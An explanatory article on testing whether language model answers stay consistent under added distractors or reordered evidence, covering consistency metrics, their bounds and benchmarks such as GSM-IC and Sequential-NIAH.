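# Testing whether language model answers stay consistent when distracting noise is added to long inputs

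## What noise, long inputs and consistent answers mean

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text, and people often use one to answer questions about documents. The input usually contains far more than the answer needs, such as whole reports, pages from a web search, or earlier turns of a conversation. Researchers who test robustness to noise want to know whether this extra text affects the answer. Noise means any change to the input that should not change the correct answer, whether the researcher adds text or moves the evidence elsewhere. Researchers ask the model the same question with a clean input and with a noisy one, then compare the results.

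The usual measure is accuracy, the share of questions the model answers correctly under one condition. Accuracy can stay level while many individual answers change, because noise may turn some right answers wrong and about as many wrong answers right. *The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, 2026) reports this pattern in recent models when strings of made-up words are put before benchmark questions. Steady accuracy is little help to someone who needs the answer to one particular question, so a test of stability has to compare answers question by question.

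### Long inputs

Models process text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. In ordinary English, a token averages roughly four characters. Meaningless text breaks into smaller pieces. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, 10,000 tokens of made-up words came to only about 21,000 characters. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take in at once, counting the question, the documents and any conversation so far. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) dates the era of long inputs to Google's Gemini 1.5, a 2024 model with a window of a million tokens, enough for several long novels.

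In question answering over long inputs, researchers give the model a question and a long text containing the gold passage, which has the evidence for the answer. Some questions need two or more gold passages. Scoring is easy when the model picks a letter from a list. For free-form answers, a program may search the response for the reference answer as a string of characters, or a model grader, which is a second language model, may judge whether the two answers match. Graders can be inconsistent too. If a grader accepts "NYC" for "New York City" once and rejects it the next time, the results will show a change even though the model gave the same answer.

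Needle tests are a simplified version of the task. The tester inserts a short fact, the needle, into a long unrelated text and then asks the model for it. For example, the tester might insert "The bicycle shed opens with code 4417" into three hundred pages of essays and ask for the code. Repeating this at different depths and lengths shows where the model fails to find the fact. Gemini 1.5 already had near-perfect recall on such tests, and Lee and colleagues complain that most benchmarks for long inputs still follow the same pattern and rarely require reasoning among distractions. Their complaint seems fair, because a sentence about a bicycle shed stands out among essays, and finding it there is weak evidence that the model could find the right code when ten other passages also mention sheds and codes.

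That kind of input is common in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a search system fetches documents that resemble the question and software adds them to the input for the model to use in its answer. Because the search selects documents by resemblance, even the useless ones tend to be on the right topic. A small change in the search query can also return the same documents in a different order.

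### Kinds of noise

In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) used a question about which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII and a Wikipedia paragraph about Super Bowl 50 that contains the answer, John Elway. A distractor is any added text that does not help answer the question. A hard distractor, which some papers call a "hard negative", is on the same topic as the question but does not contain the answer.

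| Kind of noise | What it could look like for the Elway question |
|---|---|
| Meaningless strings | "torvu eshkla mib rondep", and so on for several pages |
| Unrelated text | A web page about pruning apple trees |
| Chat history | An earlier exchange about the wording of a cover letter |
| Hard distractor | "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." |
| Moved or reordered evidence | The sentence about Elway moves from the middle of the input to the end |

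The type of noise affects what a researcher can conclude from a changed answer. Made-up words have no meaning that could explain the change, but long stretches of them are rare in real use, where unrelated documents and old conversations do appear. A hard distractor both lengthens the input and offers a competing answer, so separating those effects requires a comparison with unrelated text of the same length. Moving the evidence changes neither the words nor the total length, although it can separate a pronoun from the name it refers to. In older systems, this did less harm than adding text. *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* (Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense, 2024), a survey, cites one study in which shuffling the text lowered scores slightly and several in which distractors cut performance by half or more.

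Text that contradicts the gold passage is different from noise. If the paragraph is edited to name Steve Young as the 38-year-old winner of Super Bowl XXXIII, a model that now answers "Steve Young" has followed its input, and the change should not count as a failure of robustness. Shaier and colleagues argue that a model should keep the true answer when the original passage comes with a distractor, and change its answer when the passage itself supports a different one. In their view, relevant text in the input should always take priority over what the model learned in training. That rule is debatable, and it doesn't cover inputs that contain both the gold passage and its contradiction, where the best reply may be to point out the conflict. Tests of noise avoid the dispute by leaving out contradictory text.

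Keeping genuine answers out of the noise takes some checking. Jia and Liang read 100 cases in which their added sentence had misled a system and found one where the sentence could pass for a genuine answer.

### Distracting sentences and invariance tests

The same experiment was an early demonstration of how much adding one irrelevant sentence could lower scores. Jia and Liang used SQuAD, a collection of more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. For a question about which ABC division handles domestic television distribution, their program changed "ABC" to "NBC" and "domestic" to "foreign", added a stock fake answer, and turned the result into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Crowdworkers corrected the grammar and removed sentences that contradicted the true answer. From the remaining versions, at most five, the program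 chose the one that most reduced the tested system's score. Across sixteen systems, the average F1 score, which measures word overlap between an answer and the reference answer, fell from 75% to 36%.

Keeping only the worst result from several versions exaggerates the effect. Human F1 also fell, from 92.6% to 79.5%, partly because someone is likely to make a mistake in five attempts. With one approved sentence chosen at random, people scored 89.2%, while a leading system of the time still fell from 80.0% to 46.9%. Keeping the worst result also hides almost all cases where an answer improves, and Jia and Liang's error analysis could not count any improvements because it covered only questions that a system had first got right.

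*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) presents CheckList, a method for testing language software that borrows from software engineering. Its invariance test changes an input in a way that should not affect the answer, then counts how often the answer changes. The test needs no answer key because it compares a system's outputs with each other. For a system with an F1 score of 93% on SQuAD, the failure rate was 9.8% when the testers added an irrelevant sentence to the passage and 11.6% when they swapped two neighbouring letters in the question. Any changed answer counts as a failure, so the failure rate alone does not show whether the change made a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right.

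### Three senses of consistency

"Consistent" can therefore mean different things, and the same data can yield a high figure in one sense and a low one in another.

Correctness consistency is the share of questions that a model still gets right, or still gets wrong, after noise is added. A flip is a change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) uses "flip" for the same change in compressed models, which store their numbers less precisely to save memory.

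Answer consistency is the share of questions that get the same answer under noise, whether or not it is correct.

Distribution consistency applies when researchers put each question many times. Most models choose each token partly at random, so repeated runs produce a spread of answers, and the measure is how similar that spread is with and without noise. Suppose twenty runs on the clean input give "Elway" fourteen times and "Manning" six times, and twenty runs on the noisy input give eleven and nine. The commonest answer is still "Elway". To measure the shift, add up the absolute differences between the shares and halve the sum:

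(|0.70 − 0.55| + |0.30 − 0.45|) / 2 = 0.15

The distance is 0 if the two spreads are identical and 1 if they have no answers in common. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of how far one can compress a small model before its decisions change, reports this distance alongside the number of flips because it detects changes too small to cause a flip. Part of the 0.15 may be due to chance, since two batches of twenty runs would differ somewhat even if the added text had no effect. This chance difference is the noise floor.

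None of the three measures reflects quality. A program that picks option A on every four-option question is perfectly consistent in all three senses, but it scores about 25% if the correct letters are evenly spread. Shaier and colleagues accept this. They want a model that does not know the answer and receives only irrelevant text to give the same answer as it would with no text, "even when wrong".

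A model can also exchange one wrong answer for another. If it says "Peyton Manning" on the clean input and "Jeff Dean" on the noisy one, the result is wrong both times, so the question counts as stable for correctness consistency and as changed for answer consistency. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, give this case its own category, "changed error", in a study of image recognition. Their other four categories are a right answer kept, a right answer lost, a wrong answer corrected, and the same wrong answer given twice. As long as each question has a single correct answer, the categories fit together simply:

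answer consistency = correctness consistency − share of changed errors

Answer consistency can never be higher than consistency of correctness, because a model can switch from one wrong answer to another. The two are equal on yes/no questions, which have only one wrong answer, and can differ most on open questions.

### Right and wrong before and after noise

The arithmetic is easiest to follow in a two-by-two table. For example, a model might answer 120 of 200 questions correctly on the clean input. With noise added, it gets 20 of those 120 wrong and 18 of the other 80 right.

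| | Right with noise | Wrong with noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right on clean input** | 100 | 20 | 120 |
| **Wrong on clean input** | 18 | 62 | 80 |
| **Total** | 118 | 82 | 200 |

When noise is added, accuracy falls from 120 out of 200 (60%) to 118 out of 200 (59%), but 38 results flip. Of the 120 answers that were right at first, 20 (one in six) become wrong, while 18 that were wrong become right. The other 162 results stay the same (100 right and 62 wrong), so correctness consistency is 162 / 200, or 81%.

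The table doesn't show how often the model repeated the same wrong answer on the 62 questions it got wrong both times, so answer consistency could be anywhere from 50% to 81%. If the model gave a different wrong answer to 25 of them, answer consistency would be 137 out of 200, or 68.5%. The table also doesn't establish that the noise caused all 38 flips, because some models change their answers when they run twice on the identical clean input. A rerun baseline measures how often this happens.

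*The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026) uses the same table to compare language models with their compressed versions. Its main measure, "correctness agreement", is the top-left cell alone, which would be 50% here. This is easy to confuse with correctness consistency, which also counts the questions that stay wrong.

Gains and losses do cancel in practice, at least in research on compression, where large collections of paired results exist. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examined 1,707 comparisons between a model and its compressed version on a given test. The two accuracies were exactly equal in 145 of them, but in 128 of those 145 the two versions got different questions right. In the most extreme case, a test of 198 questions, the compressed model lost 34 correct answers and gained 34 others. Singh warns against treating that case as typical,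 since exact ties are more likely to occur by chance on a small test. The median share of changed results among the 145 was 7.2%. These rates do not carry over to noise, which alters the input rather than the model, but gains and losses can be counted in the same way.

### How accuracy limits consistency

Correctness consistency is a separate quantity from accuracy, but the two accuracies do restrict the values it can take. Write a for accuracy on the clean input, b for accuracy on the noisy input, and x for the share of questions that the model gets right both times. The other three cells of the table follow:

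- right, then wrong: a − x
- wrong, then right: b − x
- wrong both times: 1 − a − b + x

Correctness consistency is the share right both times plus the share wrong both times, which comes to 1 − a − b + 2x. It rises and falls with x, so the limits on x determine its limits. Because no cell can be negative, x can be no larger than the smaller of a and b, and no smaller than zero or a + b − 1, whichever is larger. Substituting these limits into the formula shows that correctness consistency must lie between |a + b − 1| and 1 − |a − b|. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) states the same bounds for a different purpose, comparing the mistakes of people with those of image-recognition systems.

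For the example above, with accuracies of 60% and 59%, the bounds are 19% and 99%, so we can tell very little about stability from the accuracies alone. At 90% and 90%, the range is much narrower. Out of 200 questions, the model gets 20 wrong on each run. At most 40 results can flip, which happens when the two sets of 20 have no question in common. The other 160 results stay the same, so consistency is at least 80%. The minimum is also 80% for a very weak model with 10% accuracy on both runs.

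This means that comparing models' raw consistency scores can mislead. Suppose one model has 90% accuracy in both conditions and 85% consistency, and another has 60% accuracy in both and 75% consistency. The first model's consistency is higher, but it is close to the 80% minimum that its accuracy permits, while the second model's is far above its minimum of 20%.

One remedy is to subtract the agreement expected by chance. Two unrelated systems with accuracies a and b would both be right on a share ab of the questions and both wrong on a share (1 − a)(1 − b). Their chance agreement is the sum of these shares, which is 82% if both systems are 90% accurate and 52% if both are 60% accurate. Cohen's kappa, which Geirhos and colleagues use, is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by one minus the chance agreement. The more accurate model has a kappa of about 0.17 and the other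 about 0.48, which reverses their order. For the 200-question example, kappa is about 0.61.

A kappa of zero is too low a standard for a noise test, because one model answering the same question twice should agree with itself far more often than two unrelated systems would. The correction is also incomplete, since kappa still depends on the two accuracies, as Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*. Kappa is undefined when both accuracies are 100%, and it is zero when only one is, however high the other. A consistency figure, corrected or not, is hard to interpret unless the two accuracies are reported with it.

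## Grade-school problems with one irrelevant sentence (2023)

In an early experiment with language models, *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) added one irrelevant sentence at a time to arithmetic problems. They tried many distractors on each problem, which let them score average accuracy and stability separately. The problems are only a few sentences long, so the results do not show the effect of input length, but later work on long inputs faces the same scoring problems.

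The GSM-IC benchmark (Grade-School Math with Irrelevant Context) takes its problems from GSM8K, a widely used collection of school word problems. In one problem, Lucy has $65 in the bank, deposits $15 and withdraws $4, and the task is to find her balance. The added sentence is "Lucy's mother's monthly rent is $10." The answer is $76 with or without it. When the sentence was included, the model also subtracted the rent and answered $66. It made the same mistake with three different styles of prompt.

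### Building the variants

Shi and colleagues drew 1,000 problems at random and picked 100 that at least one of their prompting methods could solve. These take two to seven steps, and 60 take only two. Each problem has eight sentence templates, most with blanks for a person and a number. Half of the templates stay close to the problem's topic, and the rest are off topic, such as "The shoe size of [ROLE] is [NUMBER]." The blanks are filled from ten names, of which five overlap with the problem ("Lucy's mother") and five do not (Ada, Jack), and eight numbers, of which four are within a factor of ten of those in the problem or its solution.

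Using every combination would give 8 × 10 × 8 = 640 variants per problem. The full benchmark has 58,052 variants, or about 580 per problem, presumably because some templates lack one of the blanks.

The researchers checked by hand that the added sentences were acceptable English and did not change the answer. A sentence about a father's savings, for example, could change the answer because family members may share money. In a problem about Kim's cherry saplings, a new sentence about Kim's mother made it unclear who "she" was in the final question, so the researchers replaced "she" with "Kim".

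### Micro, macro and normalized accuracy

GSM-IC has two main scores, and a third that adjusts either of them for accuracy on the clean problems:

micro accuracy = variants solved / all variants

macro accuracy = base problems with every variant solved / all base problems

normalized accuracy = micro or macro accuracy / accuracy on the clean base problems

If a model solves all 40 variants of one problem and 38 of the 40 variants of another, its micro accuracy is 97.5% and its macro accuracy is 50%.

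Macro accuracy is close to correctness consistency but stricter, because it counts a problem the model always gets wrong as a failure, even though the result never changes. Normalized accuracy partly corrects for this, but it does not count flips between right and wrong answers.

### What the 2023 models scored

Shi and colleagues sampled 4,000 of the 58,052 variants because running them all would have been expensive. The sample covered all 100 problems, so the published figures are based on about 40 variants per problem. Most of these figures come from code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of the time. Chain-of-thought prompts include one worked example with its reasoning, while zero-shot prompts give only an instruction to think step by step. Least-to-most prompts have the model split the problem into smaller questions first, and program prompts have it write a short program that computes the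 answer.

| Prompting method | Clean accuracy | Micro | Macro | Macro with instruction | Macro with voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 95% | 72.4% | 6% | 15% | 30% |
| Least-to-most | 94% | 77.5% | 18% | 25% | 45% |
| Program | 83% | 54.4% | 5% | 6% | 13% |
| Zero-shot | 44% | 29.0% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The 18% in the macro column is a share of all 100 problems. Dividing it by the 94% that the same method solved on clean input gives the normalized figure, 19.1%. Shi and colleagues, however, summarize the column by writing that the model consistently solved no more than 18% of the problems it could solve at first.

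The two scores diverged widely for a second OpenAI model, text-davinci-003. With least-to-most prompts, it solved 81% of the clean problems and 76.3% of the variants, a normalized micro accuracy of 94.2%. By that measure it was more robust than code-davinci-002, which scored 82.4%, but it solved every variant of only 5% of the problems, compared with 18% for code-davinci-002.

The topic of the added sentence had the largest effect. With chain-of-thought prompts, code-davinci-002 solved 63.1% of the variants with an on-topic sentence and 80.7% of those with an off-topic one. Overlapping names lowered accuracy by about 8 points, and numbers of similar size lowered it by about 4.

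Accuracy improved with majority voting, in which the model answers each problem 20 times with some randomness and the most common answer counts. For least-to-most prompts, this raised micro accuracy from 77.5% to 93.4% and macro accuracy from 18% to 45%. At least one of the 20 answers was right for 99.7% of the variants, so the model could nearly always find the solution, but not reliably. Adding the line "Feel free to ignore irrelevant information given in the questions" to the prompt raised macro accuracy by 9 points for chain-of-thought prompts and by 7 for least-to-most. Putting an irrelevant sentence into the worked example had a similar effect. The added line raised accuracy by only 1 to 1.5 points with code-davinci-002 on a separate set of questions about long football reports, which naturally contain details the questions do not need.

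The experiment used only 100 problems that were solvable in their clean form, which inflated the clean scores. The chain-of-thought prompt scored 95% on these problems but about 60% on a wider sample of GSM8K. Some of those correct answers were probably fragile, and almost any edit to the problem might have changed them. Without a control that adds a harmless sentence, it is hard to tell how much of the drop came from distraction.

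### Why the number of variants matters

A macro score also depends on how many variants each problem has. If a model solves each variant with probability 0.99 and its errors are independent, it solves all n variants of a problem with probability 0.99ⁿ. The same model would therefore look much less consistent on the full benchmark, where that probability is 0.3% for 580 variants per problem, than on the sample of 4,000, where it is 67% for 40.

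Errors are not independent across variants. If every variant had the same 77.5% chance of success, the chance of solving 40 in a row would be about 0.004%, but the measured macro accuracy was 18%. The model evidently solves some problems with almost any distractor and often fails on others. Under least-to-most prompts, it still solved an average of about 73% of the variants of each of the 82 problems that failed.

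Macro accuracy still depends on the number of variants per problem, as the published breakdown shows. When Shi and colleagues counted only on-topic sentences, the harder kind, micro accuracy for least-to-most prompts fell from 77.5% to 70.8%, but macro accuracy rose from 18% to 23.5% because each problem had only about half as many chances to fail. The 18% is also an upper limit for the full benchmark, since adding variants can only reduce the number of problems solved in every variant. Two macro scores are comparable only when they use the same number of variants per problem. The same is true of long-document scores that require every version to agree.

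### More distractors per problem

*How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduced GSM-DC, a benchmark that adds as many as fifteen irrelevant sentences to a problem, whereas GSM-IC adds one. A program first draws a graph in which each node is a quantity and each link is a relation, such as "one more than". It fixes the path of nodes that leads to the answer, attaches other nodes that don't affect the answer, and writes everything out as sentences in shuffled order. The researchers can therefore set the number of steps and the number of distractors separately.

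Because the program has the correct path, it can also check each line of a solution. Step accuracy requires every calculation to be right. Path accuracy requires the model to use the right quantities but allows arithmetic mistakes. Answer accuracy depends only on the final number.

Yang and colleagues tested six models on problems of two to five steps, with 100 problems per condition. On five-step problems, Grok-3-Beta's step accuracy fell from 43% with one distractor to 19% with fifteen, and GPT-4.1's fell from 26% to 2%. Step accuracy counts a whole solution as wrong if any line is faulty, but answer accuracy stayed relatively high. The problems also use arithmetic modulo 5, in which 3 + 2 equals 0, so a model can make mistakes even when the distractors have no effect.

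They also fit a rough power law, in which the error rate grows with the number of distractors raised to an exponent. For Grok-3-Beta, the exponent is about 0.11 for two-step problems and 0.49 for five-step problems. The second value is hard to reconcile with the scores above, because it implies nearly four times as many errors with fifteen distractors as with one, while the step error rate rose from 57% to 81%, or about 1.4 times. Distractors plausibly do more harm in longer problems, but the exponent does not reliably show how much more.

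They also trained a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, on clean problems of up to fifteen steps. Its step accuracy was 82.0% on clean tests but 35.9% on tests with distractors. When the same model was trained instead on problems with many distractors, it scored 82.3% on clean tests and 78.0% on tests with distractors. Clean accuracy was almost identical in the two cases, so measuring it alone would not have revealed the difference in robustness.

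### Newer models

Simple distractors affect stronger models much less. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) added irrelevant but on-topic sentences to 100 GSM8K problems, making 605 variants. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 98.0% on the clean problems and 96.6% on the variants, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 94.3% and 94.7%. The older GPT-4o-mini dropped from 89.3% to 68.3%.

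Golsefid's "Stability" score on the variants is a weighted accuracy in which variants with more of their text changed count for more. It does not compare a model's answers with each other. The small model Phi4-mini scored 72.3% on the clean problems and 72.9% on the variants. Even if both figures were plain accuracies, its correctness consistency could be anywhere between 45% and 99%. Golsefid ran each clean problem three times but used only the average, although the separate runs could have provided a rerun baseline.

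Differences between models reappear with more distractors, even between models that score well with one. *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (2026) reports accuracy on math problems with 1 to 50 distractors. Over that range, Qwen3-14B fell only from 92.5% to 91.0%, while Qwen3-4B fell from 96.5% to 80.0% and Llama 3.1 8B from 74.5% to 44.0%.

The good result for Gemini 2.5 Flash may not carry over to other languages or harder problems. In *BanglaMATH* (2025), a benchmark of Bangla math problems for grades 6 to 8, the accuracy of both Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 fell by about 20% with two distractors. That test had only 60 problems, with distractors written by hand.

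### Is the added sentence really irrelevant?

Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, include the harmless control that GSM-IC lacked. They added three kinds of clause to templated versions of GSM8K problems, with 5,000 questions per condition: a neutral description without digits, a neutral description containing the same numbers as the distractor, and the distractor itself, which sounds as if it might matter. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the models reasoned step by step.

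| Added clause | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, no digits | −1.0 | −0.3 | −0.5 |
| Neutral, same numbers | −5.2 | −7.6 | −2.1 |
| Plausible distractor | −17.1 | −30.3 | −15.6 |

The extra words alone barely changed average accuracy. Stray numbers lowered it somewhat, but most of the loss came from what the distractor appeared to mean. This is good evidence that these models get distracted, provided the distractors are truly irrelevant. But the more relevant a clause sounds, the more reasonable it is to use it.

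*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) supports this objection. It repeats a 2024 experiment in which researchers at Apple added one supposedly irrelevant clause to each problem and GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.0%. Apple did not release those questions, so the retest used 945 new clauses written by Claude Opus 4.6. Before filtering, the drop was similar to the original. GPT-5.5 then judged which clauses were truly irrelevant and kept only 117. On those, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 0 to 2 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from no loss.

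The retest gives fair evidence that many "irrelevant" clauses are ambiguous. One rejected clause says that some baskets in a basketball problem were later confirmed as two-pointers instead of three-pointers, and a careful person might well adjust the total. Other rejections are more doubtful, such as that of a remark that the goods were on sale at a different price last month. If a language model rejects the clauses that would have misled it, the remaining ones will be easy for similar models, and the drop will shrink whether or not the rejected clauses were ambiguous. A second auditor, Claude Opus, kept 36% of the clauses, compared with 12% for the first, and the two agreed only weakly (kappa 0.32). The drops were still indistinguishable from zero on the larger set, which supports the retest, but with only 117 questions, a real loss of a few points could easily go unnoticed. A stronger check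 would have people judge the clauses without seeing how any model answered.

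## Moving and reordering facts in long documents (2025)

In the word-problem experiments, researchers added a sentence and left the rest of the problem unchanged. In *Sequential-NIAH*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used documents of up to 128,000 tokens, and most of their noise moves the evidence within the document or changes its order, without adding text. They report both accuracy and consistency for the same 200 questions. Moving the evidence hardly affected accuracy, but for each of the three models tested, more than half of the questions changed result at least once.

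### The task

NIAH stands for "needle in a haystack", the usual name for needle tests. Here each question has between 3 and 15 needles, and the model must list them all, usually in the right order. In one example, the needles are diary entries by an invented person, Donald Anderson, with dates in mixed formats such as "August-11-2000" and "2000/08/28". The entries appear out of sequence in an unrelated text, hundreds or thousands of words apart, and the model has to put them back in order.

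The benchmark has 14,000 questions, of which 2,000 are for testing. In total, 6,000 questions come from invented diaries and 5,014 from databases of real events, such as dealings between two countries. The other 2,986 are practical questions whose answers are a series of steps, such as how to rescue burnt rice. Slightly under half of all the questions are in Chinese.

To build an input for a question with k needles, a program cuts a long text, such as a novel or a patent, at k random full stops. It shuffles the needles, inserts one at each cut, and adds the question. Each needle names its subject in full, so moving it does not leave a pronoun without its noun.

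An answer counts as right only if it contains every item and nothing extra, in the correct order where the question requires one. A model with an independent 95% chance of finding each needle would find all eight in a typical question only 66% of the time. On the full test, Gemini 1.5 Pro did best, with 63.5% of the questions right. Qwen 2.5 72B got about 50%, Llama 3.3 70B about 40% and GPT-4o about 28%. All four are 2024 models. Omissions were the most common fault. Of Gemini's wrong answers, 64.5% left out at least one item and 23.4% had items in the wrong order, with some doing both.

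### The grader

String matching would fail on such lists because models rephrase the items, so Yu and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 32B as a grader. They damaged correct answers by shuffling, removing or adding items, then trained the grader on 6,000 examples, each with a verdict and a reason. On 1,960 further examples, its verdicts were correct 99.49% of the time, compared with 96.07% for GPT-4o and 87.09% for Claude 3.5.

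All ten of its mistakes involved answers that were complete but in shuffled order. It wrongly rejected eight of them, even though the question had not asked for an order, and wrongly accepted the other two.

The 99.49% figure probably overstates how well the grader would do in real use. The test answers were damaged by the same procedure as the training answers, and their faults are clear-cut because each item is either present or missing. Real models merge two items into one, drop half a detail or add a comment, and Yu and colleagues do not report how often the grader agrees with people on such answers. Going by the grader's explanations, 65% of GPT-4o's wrong answers fall in a catch-all category for irrelevant or additional content, so GPT-4o's low score may partly reflect how it presents answers rather than what it finds.

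A model can also fail the questions about steps by choosing a reasonable alternative order. For example, the steps for the burnt rice include stirring it gently and adding some oil, which a sensible cook could do in either order. This problem remains even though GPT-4o screened the questions to keep only those with a strict logical order and the researchers checked a sample by hand.

### Twelve noisy versions of each question

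The published experiment has four kinds of noise:

- Small moves shift each needle by at most two sentences, forward or back.
- Large moves take the needles much further but keep them in the same sequence.
- Reordering keeps the positions and shuffles which needle goes in which.
- Added sentences are one or two statements that resemble a needle but do not answer the question.

One question asks what China did in 2014 in collaboration with the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). One needle states that China praised ASEAN on November 15. The added sentence, a hard distractor, states that China praised the United Nations on September 21. Hard distractors are the only kind of noise in the experiment that adds new text to the document.

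The researchers made three variants of each kind for 200 test questions, for a total of twelve noisy versions per question and 2,400 noisy inputs. An April 2025 preprint by the same team (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) covers only the three kinds that move evidence, with nine versions per question and 1,800 inputs. Its results for those kinds match the ones published in November. It also gives totals for the nine versions alone, which the tables below include.

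Accuracy, averaged over the clean set and the noisy sets:

| Model | Clean set only | Small moves | Large moves | Reordering | All nine moved versions | Added sentences | All twelve versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 | 62.5% | 65.0% | 63.1% | 64.1% | 64.4% | 53.9% | 61.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 51.5% | 48.5% | 48.3% | 48.0% | 47.6% | 43.0% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.3 | 38.0% | 38.0% | 36.5% | 42.0% | 39.0% | 29.9% | 36.3% |

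Consistency with the clean result:

| Model | Small moves | Large moves | Reordering | All nine moved versions | Added sentences | All twelve versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 | 56.5% | 52.0% | 47.5% | 30.5% | 41.5% | 17.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 67.5% | 65.5% | 64.5% | 46.5% | 64.5% | 42.0% |
| Llama 3.3 | 63.5% | 55.5% | 55.5% | 35.5% | 62.0% | 29.5% |

The accuracy figures need a correction before anyone uses them to judge the noise, because every average includes the clean set. For one kind of noise, the average covers four sets, so

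accuracy on noisy inputs = (4 × published average − clean accuracy) / 3

For Gemini, this gives 65.8% with small moves, 63.3% with large moves, 64.7% with reordering and 51.0% with added sentences.

### What the consistency score counts

Yu and colleagues' preprint defines consistency as the share of questions whose correctness "remains unchanged from the original set". When each question has several variants, this could mean comparing each variant with the clean input separately and averaging the results, or counting a question as consistent only if every variant matches it.

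The combined consistency scores are too low to be averages, so a question must count as consistent only if the model gets every version right or every version wrong. Each kind of noise has three variants, so an average over the nine moved versions would equal the mean of the three separate figures. For Gemini that mean is (56.5 + 52.0 + 47.5) / 3 = 52.0%, but the table lists 30.5%, which is lower than all three. The figure for all twelve versions is stronger evidence. By the bounds that link consistency to accuracy, Gemini's average agreement with its clean results could not be lower than about 24%, but the table lists 17.5%.

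Keeping the same result across several variants is a much stricter standard than correctness consistency between two inputs, but the second measure can still be bounded from the same figures. Gemini changed its result on 87 of the 200 questions (43.5%) in at least one of the three small-move variants. If each of those questions changed in only one variant, the average is 29 changes per variant, and if each changed in all three, it is 87. Correctness consistency for a single small-move variant therefore averaged between 56.5% and 85.5%.

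Accuracy rose by 3.3 points over the same variants, a net gain of fewer than seven questions per variant. With 29 or more flips, a gain that small means that, on average, at least 17 wrong answers became right and at least 11 right answers became wrong. No needle had moved by more than two sentences in these variants.

*Task presentation and execution paths shape LLM mathematical performance* (2026) directly counts the results that changed under a different kind of reordering, in which a model receives a draft solution and some candidate answers to a math problem. When the candidates changed places, seven of 97 results went from wrong to right and six from right to wrong, so the number correct rose from 56 to 57. According to the paper, this does not establish that order is irrelevant.

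### How much the questions differ

A consistency of 30.5% over ten versions sounds poor, but it is far above what chance would produce if all questions were equally hard. Gemini's average accuracy over the clean set and the nine moved sets was 64.4%. If each result were an independent draw with that probability, all ten would agree on a share of

0.644¹⁰ + 0.356¹⁰ ≈ 1.2%

of the questions. The same calculation gives 0.2% for Qwen, which had 46.5%, and 0.7% for Llama, which had 35.5%. As with the word problems, a model must nearly always get some questions right and nearly always get others wrong, which is unsurprising when some have three needles and others have fifteen.

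Many questions were still answered correctly in some versions and incorrectly in others. This happened with 64.5% of questions for Llama, so it got at least that share right at least once in ten tries. It solved only 38% on the clean input, so a single run badly understates what Llama can sometimes do. Gemini solved 62.5% of the clean questions but at most 30.5% in all ten versions, and at most 17.5% once the added sentences are included, so a single run overstates what it can do every time.

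### What steady accuracy shows

Yu and colleagues conclude from the steady accuracy that the benchmark is reliable. The moved and reordered versions support this for ranking models on this task, where the position of the needles matters little. Gemini scores highest, followed by Qwen and then Llama, under every kind of noise. The averages over ten sets are within four points of the clean scores, and with only 200 questions, a score near 60% has a standard error of about 3.4 points anyway.

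But the design almost guarantees steady accuracy. The clean inputs already have their needles at random places in a random order, so shuffling them again produces the same sort of input, which should be no harder on average. Luck averages out over 200 questions, so accuracy would stay steady even for a model whose individual answers depend heavily on the order. For the same reason, Llama's rise from 38.0% to 43.3% on the reordered inputs is more likely to be luck than a benefit of reordering.

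Added sentences differ from rearrangement because the clean inputs contain nothing like them. Excluding the clean set from the averages, accuracy on these inputs was 51.0% for Gemini, 40.2% for Qwen and 27.2% for Llama, about 11 points lower in each case. Yu and colleagues describe the effect of noise as acceptable because no model's score deviates by more than 6 points, but that is true only of the average over all thirteen sets, ten of which are clean or only rearranged. One or two sentences barely lengthen these documents, so the loss must come from their content. Yu and colleagues do not describe checking whether the sentences were truly invalid, which would be easy for the United Nations example and harder for a list of cooking steps.

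The consistency figures do not reveal this loss of accuracy. Qwen's consistency was 64.5% both with reordering and with added sentences. Llama's was higher with added sentences (62.0%) than with reordering (55.5%), although the added sentences reduced its accuracy far more. Llama had answered 62% of the questions wrong before any changes, and a distractor probably helps keep a wrong answer wrong, which counts as consistency.

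### Qwen's high consistency

Yu and colleagues also observe that consistency falls as they include more kinds of noise, and conclude that this clearly shows noise affects whether answers are correct. That inference fails because this score, like macro accuracy in the word-problem experiment, can only stay level or fall as the number of versions grows. Gemini's fall from 56.5% to 30.5% to 17.5% is therefore not, by itself, evidence that noise has an effect.

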